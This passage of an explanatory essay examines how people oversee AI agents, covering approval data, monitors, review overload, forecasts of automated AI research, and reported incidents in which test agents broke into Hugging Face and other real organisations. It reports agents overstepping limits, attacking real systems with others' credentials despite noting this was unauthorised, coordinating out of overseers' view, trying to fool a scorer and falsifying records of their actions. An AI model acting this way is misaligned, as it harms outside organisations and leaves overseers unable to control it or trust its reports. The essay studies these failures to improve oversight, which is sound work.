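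Now suppose one door hides a trap that works only if the player opens it second. The trap takes away far more points than the great prize is worth. A hostile adviser then has reason to direct the player to the great prize first, since this may lead the player into the trap. Both kinds of adviser make the same first suggestion, so the player can't learn from it whether the adviser is friendly. If the small prize is worth 2 points and the trap takes away 100, following the second suggestion gains points on average only if the adviser is at least 98 per cent likely to be friendly (100/102).

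An interim arrangement that ends once a system has done well on ordinary tasks has the same weakness. Good behaviour is evidence of good motives only if a badly motivated system would lose more by imitating it than it could gain later. Anyone deciding whether to release a system from human control therefore has to consider what it could do once released.

The paper proposed the experiment but did not run it. Yudkowsky later suggested a similar one to test whether people could use AI advisers they cannot trust. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) described a first game, with people in the role of the AI advisers. A weak player faced a modest chess engine, advised by three stronger players, two of whom secretly wanted him to lose.

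He won after about two and a half hours without working out which adviser was honest. At the end he thought it 70 per cent likely that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. That adviser had suggested good moves early on to gain his confidence, and had even talked him out of a queen move that the honest adviser wrongly recommended. Later the honest adviser proposed giving up a pawn to reach an endgame that the adviser thought was winning, but the player rejected the idea because it looked suspicious.

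The engine also made several mistakes that helped the player. Zane organised only two games, and the advisers were not much stronger than the person they advised, so the experiment provides very little evidence about advice from a system far more capable than its operator. It does show that an honest adviser can lose influence simply because dishonest ones are present.

### Whether supervising wears down the supervisor

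Supervision may also get worse when nobody is trying to mislead anyone. Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise AI agents for long periods lose the attention, judgement and job knowledge that supervision requires. Their position paper argues from other people's research and reports no experiment of its own.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI during colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel). In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The doctors were also using AI to help them do a job, which differs from supervising an agent that does the job.

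The paper's other evidence is less direct. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it did not test whether they had become worse at spotting errors. Another found that experienced programmers assumed both that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions are risky, but the programmers may have made them from the start. To show that supervision itself makes people worse at spotting errors, researchers would need to test the same supervisors repeatedly over months, along with similar people who do the work by hand.

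Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread to the AI. Developers often train systems on people's reactions, including whether they approve a result. A tired supervisor may approve whatever reads smoothly, and training on such approvals would favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These would be even harder to check. The paper raises this possibility but does not measure it.

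It also answers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. It also says agents are changing too quickly for people to get used to them. This second argument is weaker, because some changes could make agents easier to supervise.

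The paper proposes many remedies:

- Supervisors record their own decision before they see the agent's.
- They review related actions together, so that they approve fewer but more meaningful units of work.
- They regularly do the job without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks.
- Employers separate the supervisor's role from that of anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved.
- Employers plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the supervisor catches.

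Mitchell and colleagues tested none of these remedies, but other researchers have tested several separately. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Participants liked these designs less, which gives companies a reason not to adopt them. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues (1996) found that people noticed more failures of an automated system after they had temporarily done its task by hand. Airports already plant errors by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to check whether screeners notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite no test of all the remedies together on people who supervise agents.

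Planting errors is especially useful because it measures how often a supervisor is wrong, which determines whether his approval still improves the results. It works well for routine steps. If a supervisor reviews 1,000 actions a week and one in 100 is a planted error, he will see 50 planted errors in five weeks. If he catches 40, his employer can estimate that he catches about 80 per cent of such errors, give or take 11 percentage points.

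The same method would be nearly useless for high-level choices. An operator who sets four major goals a year, and sees one planted bad proposal for every ten real ones, would need 125 years to see 50 planted proposals. Somebody would also have to decide which proposed goals are bad, and people who disagree about that would disagree about how well the operator scored.

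## How people supervise AI agents in use, and what happened when agents exceeded their task

Companies that sell AI agents can see how people supervise them, because their products record what users approve, refuse and interrupt. Some of the most detailed records come from Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs software. It originally asked for permission by default before running a command or changing a file, which put a person in the loop for nearly every step. Users could turn these requests off and stay on the loop instead, where they could still watch and interrupt.

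### How supervision changes with experience

New users mostly approve each step. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used the agent for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, stopping the agent in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Half of all turns take less than about 45 seconds.

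Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise agents but have not necessarily stopped supervising them. On this view, an overseer must be able to step in when it matters but need not approve every action. This is close to an arrangement in which operators keep only the high-level choices.

The figures fit this account, but interruptions would rise even if people became no more watchful, because people who turn off step-by-step approval can no longer stop a bad action by refusing it and can only interrupt. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before Anthropic published them, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

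People rarely interrupt an AI agent over its goal. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, they most often stepped in to supply missing technical information or corrections (32 per cent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Only 5 per cent of the interruptions were to change the requirements.

The agent also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it stops more often than people interrupt it. In 35 per cent of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval before acting. The agent therefore often determines when a person takes part, and it writes the options the person chooses from.

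Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each action becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The percentages are rough because Anthropic's models classified both the complexity of the tasks and the human involvement, often without data on the safeguards customers had added.

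### Approving commands and approving plans

When agents ask for permission often, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Mitchell and colleagues use the same term, and in their view, having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable. They add that users have to judge whether each action is safe while doing their own work, and that agents produce plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can review them.

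Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests for single commands. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 3 per cent of commands were dangerous. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of the active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking.

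Anthropic also measured how often people catch a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. They refused about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker, which lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

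The testers caught only six commands that the checker missed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands and raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Adding a human reviewer for so small a gain is worthwhile only if reviewing takes almost no attention.

The testers had no projects of their own at stake, however, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that fewer interruptions are safe. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which people approved actions manually, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those that used the checker. This comparison is weaker, because people who choose different settings may also do different work.

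Users scrutinise plans much more than commands. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, thirteen times the rate for single permission requests. This is better evidence than the interruptions are that people move from approving steps to supervising the whole task, because it shows them focusing on decisions that settle many others. But a rejection shows only that a user engaged with the plan, not that he judged it correctly. He may reject a sound plan because he has changed his mind, and Anthropic did not insert dangerous plans into the testers' sessions to see how many they would notice.

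No longer requiring people to approve each command seems to reduce safety only slightly, because tired reviewers catch few of the dangerous ones. No one has yet measured how well people supervise an agent's work as a whole.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making the checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and on 22 October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For everything else, the checker now largely determines which steps are sent to a person. Schulman's leash depended on how developers define a "consequential" action, and the checker applies that definition case by case.

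Anthropic's staff use the checker, and it has stopped agents whose users had asked for something harmless. One user wanted read-only access to billing data, but Claude tried to use a role with full control of the account. Another agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. In both cases, the user's choice of a good goal did not constrain the agent's steps, and checking those steps prevented the harm.

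### More output than people can review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

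The company reached its target in the tenth month, when output per active developer rose to 2.09 times its level in early 2025. By then, about 90 per cent of pull requests were labelled as AI-written. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
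| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together with the growth in volume, these shares imply that about nine times as many changes as before received no human review (0.32 × 3.1 compared with 0.11). The number of changes that people did review also more than doubled, and they handled the extra work mostly by approving changes without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

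Software quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Automated review may have made up for the missing human review, or human review may not have caught much to begin with. These measures may also be too coarse to detect a decline. He and colleagues warn that the measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain, and they treat the result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

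They are also cautious about how much of the higher output AI caused, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them. Their main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is an increase of 1.46 times.

People at this company still chose what to build, but review shifted from people to automated systems as a side effect of an output target, and the company's measure of success did not reflect this shift. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory was in a similar position.

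Open-source projects show a more mixed picture. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with open-source projects in AI research and development. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of code changes that showed no trace of AI, the same as before AI agents came into use. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate was below 30 per cent. It was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, so their habits explain part of the low rate.

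Contributors' familiarity with the code does not seem to explain whose changes avoid review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted open-source pull requests closed without explicit review. Contributors with no ownership of the code submitted about two thirds of them, and changes from contributors with little ownership went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

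### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret code, or flag. OpenAI had chosen the test and the target programs. It intended the agents to be isolated from each other and to have no internet access, and it ran them with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do.

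Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. They found that the instructions clearly restricted each agent to one specific weakness. But ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other on an internal server.

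About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. An internal research model ran about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined in.

Between them, the participating agents changed every kind of high-level choice that OpenAI had made:

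| Choice | What OpenAI had set | What agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Retrieve the flag | Looked for a general way to fool the test's scorer |
| Target | The program named in the task | Attacked Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems |
| Resources | An isolated machine without internet access | Reached the internet, used other people's credentials and pooled their work |
| Limits | Work alone and use one specific weakness | Shared findings and assigned each other jobs |
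| Stopping point | The end of the agent's own task | In some cases, sacrificed their own task to run an experiment for the group |

Game programs leave the choice in the second row to people. Here the agents, not anyone at OpenAI, picked Hugging Face, because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked.

They also knew the attack was not allowed. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but then weighed this against its goal. During the main phase of the attack, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board joined it. A few refused, and some of those tried to stop others from copying private data.

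The agents developed their own approval system, using words such as "hold", "veto" and "go". In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent hesitates to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task does not cover them. Another agent then posts "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treats as authorisation to continue. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it and then went ahead. An agent that waits for approval is therefore safe only if it knows who has the authority to give it.

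All this effort gained the agents nothing, because they had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board. They kept going because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags.

The two accounts differ somewhat on why the agents did this. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a main reason, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. Both trace the behaviour to tasks that the agents could not complete honestly. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

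### Who noticed, and when

In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team at OpenAI saw one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents brought down the internal server. Staff rebuilt it, which also erased the messages, and then resumed the tests. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

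Agents set up a new board on 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert. OpenAI's investigators didn't connect the agents with Hugging Face until 20 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they found out when they asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already done so.

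A person reading the messages as they appeared could not have kept up. At ten seconds each, 70,000 messages and files would take about 194 hours to read, or about eight days without a break, and the agents produced them in a little over five days. OpenAI has AI monitors that read other models' reasoning, but they were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had by then used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring.

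Even the later investigation had to rely on AI. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also found that the agents had falsified the record of some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though every case they found was a small trial. An operator who supervises the overall work by reading reports therefore needs records that the agents cannot alter.

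### Three organisations that Anthropic's models breached

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its own hacking-test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest of the three incidents was in April. Anthropic had identified all three by 24 July and began to notify the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything.

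People had decided that the models should find a hidden flag in a fictional setting. The prompt told the models that everything was a simulation and that they had no internet access. In fact they did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other. The prompt also set no limits on where to look. Three different models responded in three ways:

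- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. In all four runs its reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it did not stop. In two of them it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, which the model then entered further. It had noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it thought the year 2026 on the systems' clocks looked staged.
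- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. It stopped by itself when it realised that the system had no connection with the exercise.

The first and third models chose a target, as OpenAI's agents had done. Mythos 5 had no information about the security company when it published the package, so no person or program had chosen the company as a target.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the test set-up than of alignment, because the models did the task they were given while mistaken about where they were. This explanation fits the research model well but Opus 4.7 less well, because Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have. The newest model behaved best, which Anthropic finds encouraging, though it cautions that three isolated incidents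 are not a controlled comparison.

### Ignored limits and missing limits

OpenAI's staff had made the high-level choices, and the agents overrode those choices. Anthropic's staff gave their models false information about the environment and left the choice of target partly open, so the models made the rest of that choice themselves while carrying out the task. The remedies therefore differ. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly listed the systems in scope. OpenAI's agents already had a clear restriction and spent days looking for ways around it.

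Instructions and controls still influence such agents. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The agents people use every day run with protections of this kind, so the July incidents are weak evidence of how often those agents exceed their tasks. The incidents also do not show how an attentive operator would have performed, because no one was watching the agents as they worked.

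### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful results, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold when it published its account on 26 August, and it acknowledged a significant cost and delays to its research. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, also lists a temporary halt in training. Both companies gave up some speed while their rivals were free to continue, which one would not expect from the argument from competition, but they paused only after the damage was done.

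OpenAI also now rewards models for recognising that a task is impossible and stopping safely, and it trains them to distrust instructions from agents without authority. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it requires AI monitoring of the reasoning in all tool-using tests and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes a plan to centralise its response to incidents, and the company is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

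For the most severe alerts, the monitors page a member of staff, who is expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At July's average rate, the agents would have exchanged nearly 300 more messages and files in that time. OpenAI therefore wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically. A program would then make one of the high-level choices, when to stop, much as the F-16's collision avoidance system takes the controls when the pilot has no time left to react. People would still decide whether to restart.

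## What people still decide in AI research, and forecasts of when that ends

In AI companies' own laboratories, researchers decide what to build, and AI agents carry out a growing share of the steps. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on this division of work. They are the most detailed figures so far available for any field on what people still decide.

AI companies have a particular reason to watch how much of their research is automated, because AI that speeds up AI research may lead to better AI, which speeds up the research again. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help. Anthropic says this has not happened yet, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

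### Research tasks at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

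The agents do a lot of work within those limits. Until June, they worked fewer total hours than OpenAI's research staff. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

AI systems still need human help. In the six months OpenAI examined, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure is approximate because an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an unclear outcome. A brief technical hint also counts the same as a change of goal. If OpenAI's researchers behave like users of Claude Code, who seldom interrupt to change the requirements, most of these interventions concerned the steps of a task rather than its goal.

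OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to work on to reporting results. Every type grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, and a decision takes few tokens to state. An agent might write 200,000 tokens of code and then 200 tokens recommending that the team drop the project. Planning would make up 0.1 per cent of its output, even if the team followed the recommendation without question.

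In August, people at OpenAI made a high-level choice that limited work on one model but did little to slow the company's research as a whole. Early evidence suggested that the model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, so on 7 August the company restricted work on it to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the training work that OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 per cent, because researchers found other uses for the computers.

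OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says this system would work "under human supervision", so people would keep a role even if OpenAI met the target on time. It also says it does not yet know how to safely reach recursive self-improvement.

### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic grades the work itself, on a scale that the research group Epoch AI devised. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks, such as monitoring a training run, and rates how far current AI automates each one:

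| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI occasionally helps with looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
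| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, applies this scale to the company's own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports the results of Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

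Level 4 is close to the interim arrangement, although the word "leads" suggests that Claude is in charge. A person makes a high-level request, the system works out the steps, and the person can correct or reject the result. The rise to 26 per cent therefore shows how fast Anthropic's staff have stopped directing the steps. They would lose the high-level choices at level 5, where, according to Mint, the system identifies a problem, decides what work it needs, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without anyone's involvement.

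The index could miss a gradual change within level 4. "Repair this test" and "find a way to make the next model better at mathematics" can both be high-level requests, but the second leaves far more choices to the system. If researchers moved from the first kind to the second, the share of work that Claude leads could stay the same while people decided less and less.

A single percentage is also a poor measure of the few tasks that matter most here. If deciding what to work on makes up 5 per cent of all research work, the index could reach 95 per cent while people still made all those decisions. It could also rise by only five points if people handed over all of them at once.

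The ratings are uncertain. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and wants other researchers to correct the list. Anthropic drew on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. A model that overestimated Claude's contribution would raise the index, and nobody outside the company can easily check the ratings.

Two measurements are also too few to establish a trend in the index. If the share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, Claude would lead 51 per cent of the work by February 2027. If the odds (the share Claude leads divided by the rest) instead grew by the same factor as before, Claude would lead at least 92 per cent by then. Either figure would be a forecast of level 4, not of when Anthropic will allow level 5.

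### How much of the agents' work people see

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly from tests of what models can do, may miss the wider effects of automation, such as whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps up with its pace. Anthropic has begun to publish figures that bear on this.

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. According to Mint, the monitor examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review. About 50 of the most urgent reach a person.

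People therefore see roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000, and programs choose which one. This is a sensible use of scarce attention if the programs rank the cases well, but people who read only the most urgent cases cannot learn what the monitors overlook. Christiano's proposal instead sends people a random sample.

Even a small random sample could be useful. If Anthropic's staff also read 50 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts a week and found nothing wrong for a year, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 870 unflagged transcripts contained a problem they would notice. That would rule out common failures, but not a rare, disastrous one or one that the agents had hidden well.

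### Engineering and research judgement

AI systems have become good at repeating research that people have already done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, a test in which a system receives the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun everything and confirm the results. Systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had nearly reached the maximum score.

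Open-ended research is harder to hand over to AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

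Two cases are very few, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. The authors knew the questions better than anyone else, but because they had already answered them in their own way, they may have judged other approaches harshly. Still, the outcome fits OpenAI's account, in which people decide which results are worth pursuing. It also suggests that choosing only the goal is not enough. An operator who set one of these questions and came back at the end would have found finished work that experts did not accept. To catch the problem, the operator would have needed to check the work along the way or know the field well enough to reject the result.

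The result is consistent with Anthropic's index, because a laboratory can hand over hundreds of smaller tasks to AI, such as repairing a training run or comparing two versions of a model, and still rely on people to interpret the results.

### An outside look at Anthropic

The most important new evidence since then comes from METR, one of the two organisations that investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to staff interviews and data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

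METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considers this estimate very uncertain. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, instead of twice as fast.

People still run the research at Anthropic, and they told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that one of METR's conclusions was that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play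 a larger role soon".

Anthropic employees gave a far higher estimate in informal polls in October, when those using the most capable internal model estimated that they worked about 12 times as fast as they would without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because individual speedups don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. By Amdahl's law, if staff did half of the work 12 times as fast and the other half at the usual speed, all of the work together would go only about 1.85 times as fast. The slower half would include waiting for experiments and making the decisions still left to people.

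METR's figure could be wrong in either direction. The index of test scores behind it covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more research tasks.

Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended this by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, complains more generally in *When AI Builds AI* that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary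 releases by companies.

### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

If the pace of AI research doubles, that could be a one-time gain from better tools or the start of a self-reinforcing process. Which one it is depends on how much each improvement speeds up research compared with how much harder the next one is to find.

Suppose the first of several equal improvements in AI takes 12 months, and each one makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each improvement needs 1.2 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 9.6 months (12 × 1.2/1.5), the third 7.7 and the fourth 6.1, so the feedback loop sustains itself. If each needs 1.8 times as much, the second takes 14.4 months and the third 17.3, so progress slows even though AI helps more with each improvement.

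METR has observed progress speeding up once, over about a year. This could be the start of a self-sustaining loop, or a one-time gain from agents having recently become good at programming. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. According to Infobae, it has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

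Human decisions would limit the speed of such a loop. If people need two weeks to review each improvement and decide what to build next, no cycle can take less than two weeks, however fast the research becomes. At first, the review adds about 4 per cent to a 12-month cycle. Once the research takes two weeks, the review doubles the length of the cycle. A company that keeps these decisions therefore accepts a proportionally greater delay as research speeds up, in return for a chance to examine each system before it helps to build the next.

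### What the forecasts date

Forecasts of how soon AI will take over more of this work concern different events. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that the centaur phase in software "may be very brief". In May, Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, gave probabilities for an AI system building its successor without people. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and people with strong forecasting records about AGI. In November the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended the trend in METR's findings to recursive self-improvement.

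| Source | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, February 2026 | End of the phase in which people and AI work on software as a team | "may be very brief" |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AGI | Median of 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Clark, May 2026 | A successor built with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) |
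| thezvi, November 2026 | Full recursive self-improvement | Possibly less than a year away |

Amodei's comparison with chess leaves a wide range of possible lengths for the centaur phase, the period when a person and software together outperform the software alone. Branwen estimates that this phase lasted barely a decade in chess and a year at best in Go. The comparison is also about performance, so the phase can end while a person still decides what the software is for.

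The institute's date is much later than Clark's, partly because, under its survey's definition, an AI is AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system could build its own successor and still fall short of that standard in law or teaching. The date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The experts' median probability of that was 80 per cent, so a forecaster who held both median views would see only a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The superforecasters' median date, on the same condition, was 2047.

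Definitions probably do not explain the whole gap of more than two decades. Someone who expects AI to build its own successors by 2028, each much better than the last, would hardly expect AGI to take another twenty years. The experts may doubt that AI will build its successor so soon, or that the process will sustain itself. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

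The shorter forecasts have weaknesses too. Amodei and Clark know unpublished results, but they also help run a company whose value depends on rapid progress. OpenAI's date is a plan rather than a forecast. Clark's own estimate implies a chance of about 40 per cent that the event will come after 2028 or never. thezvi calls his extrapolation naive and acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that research could run into obstacles.

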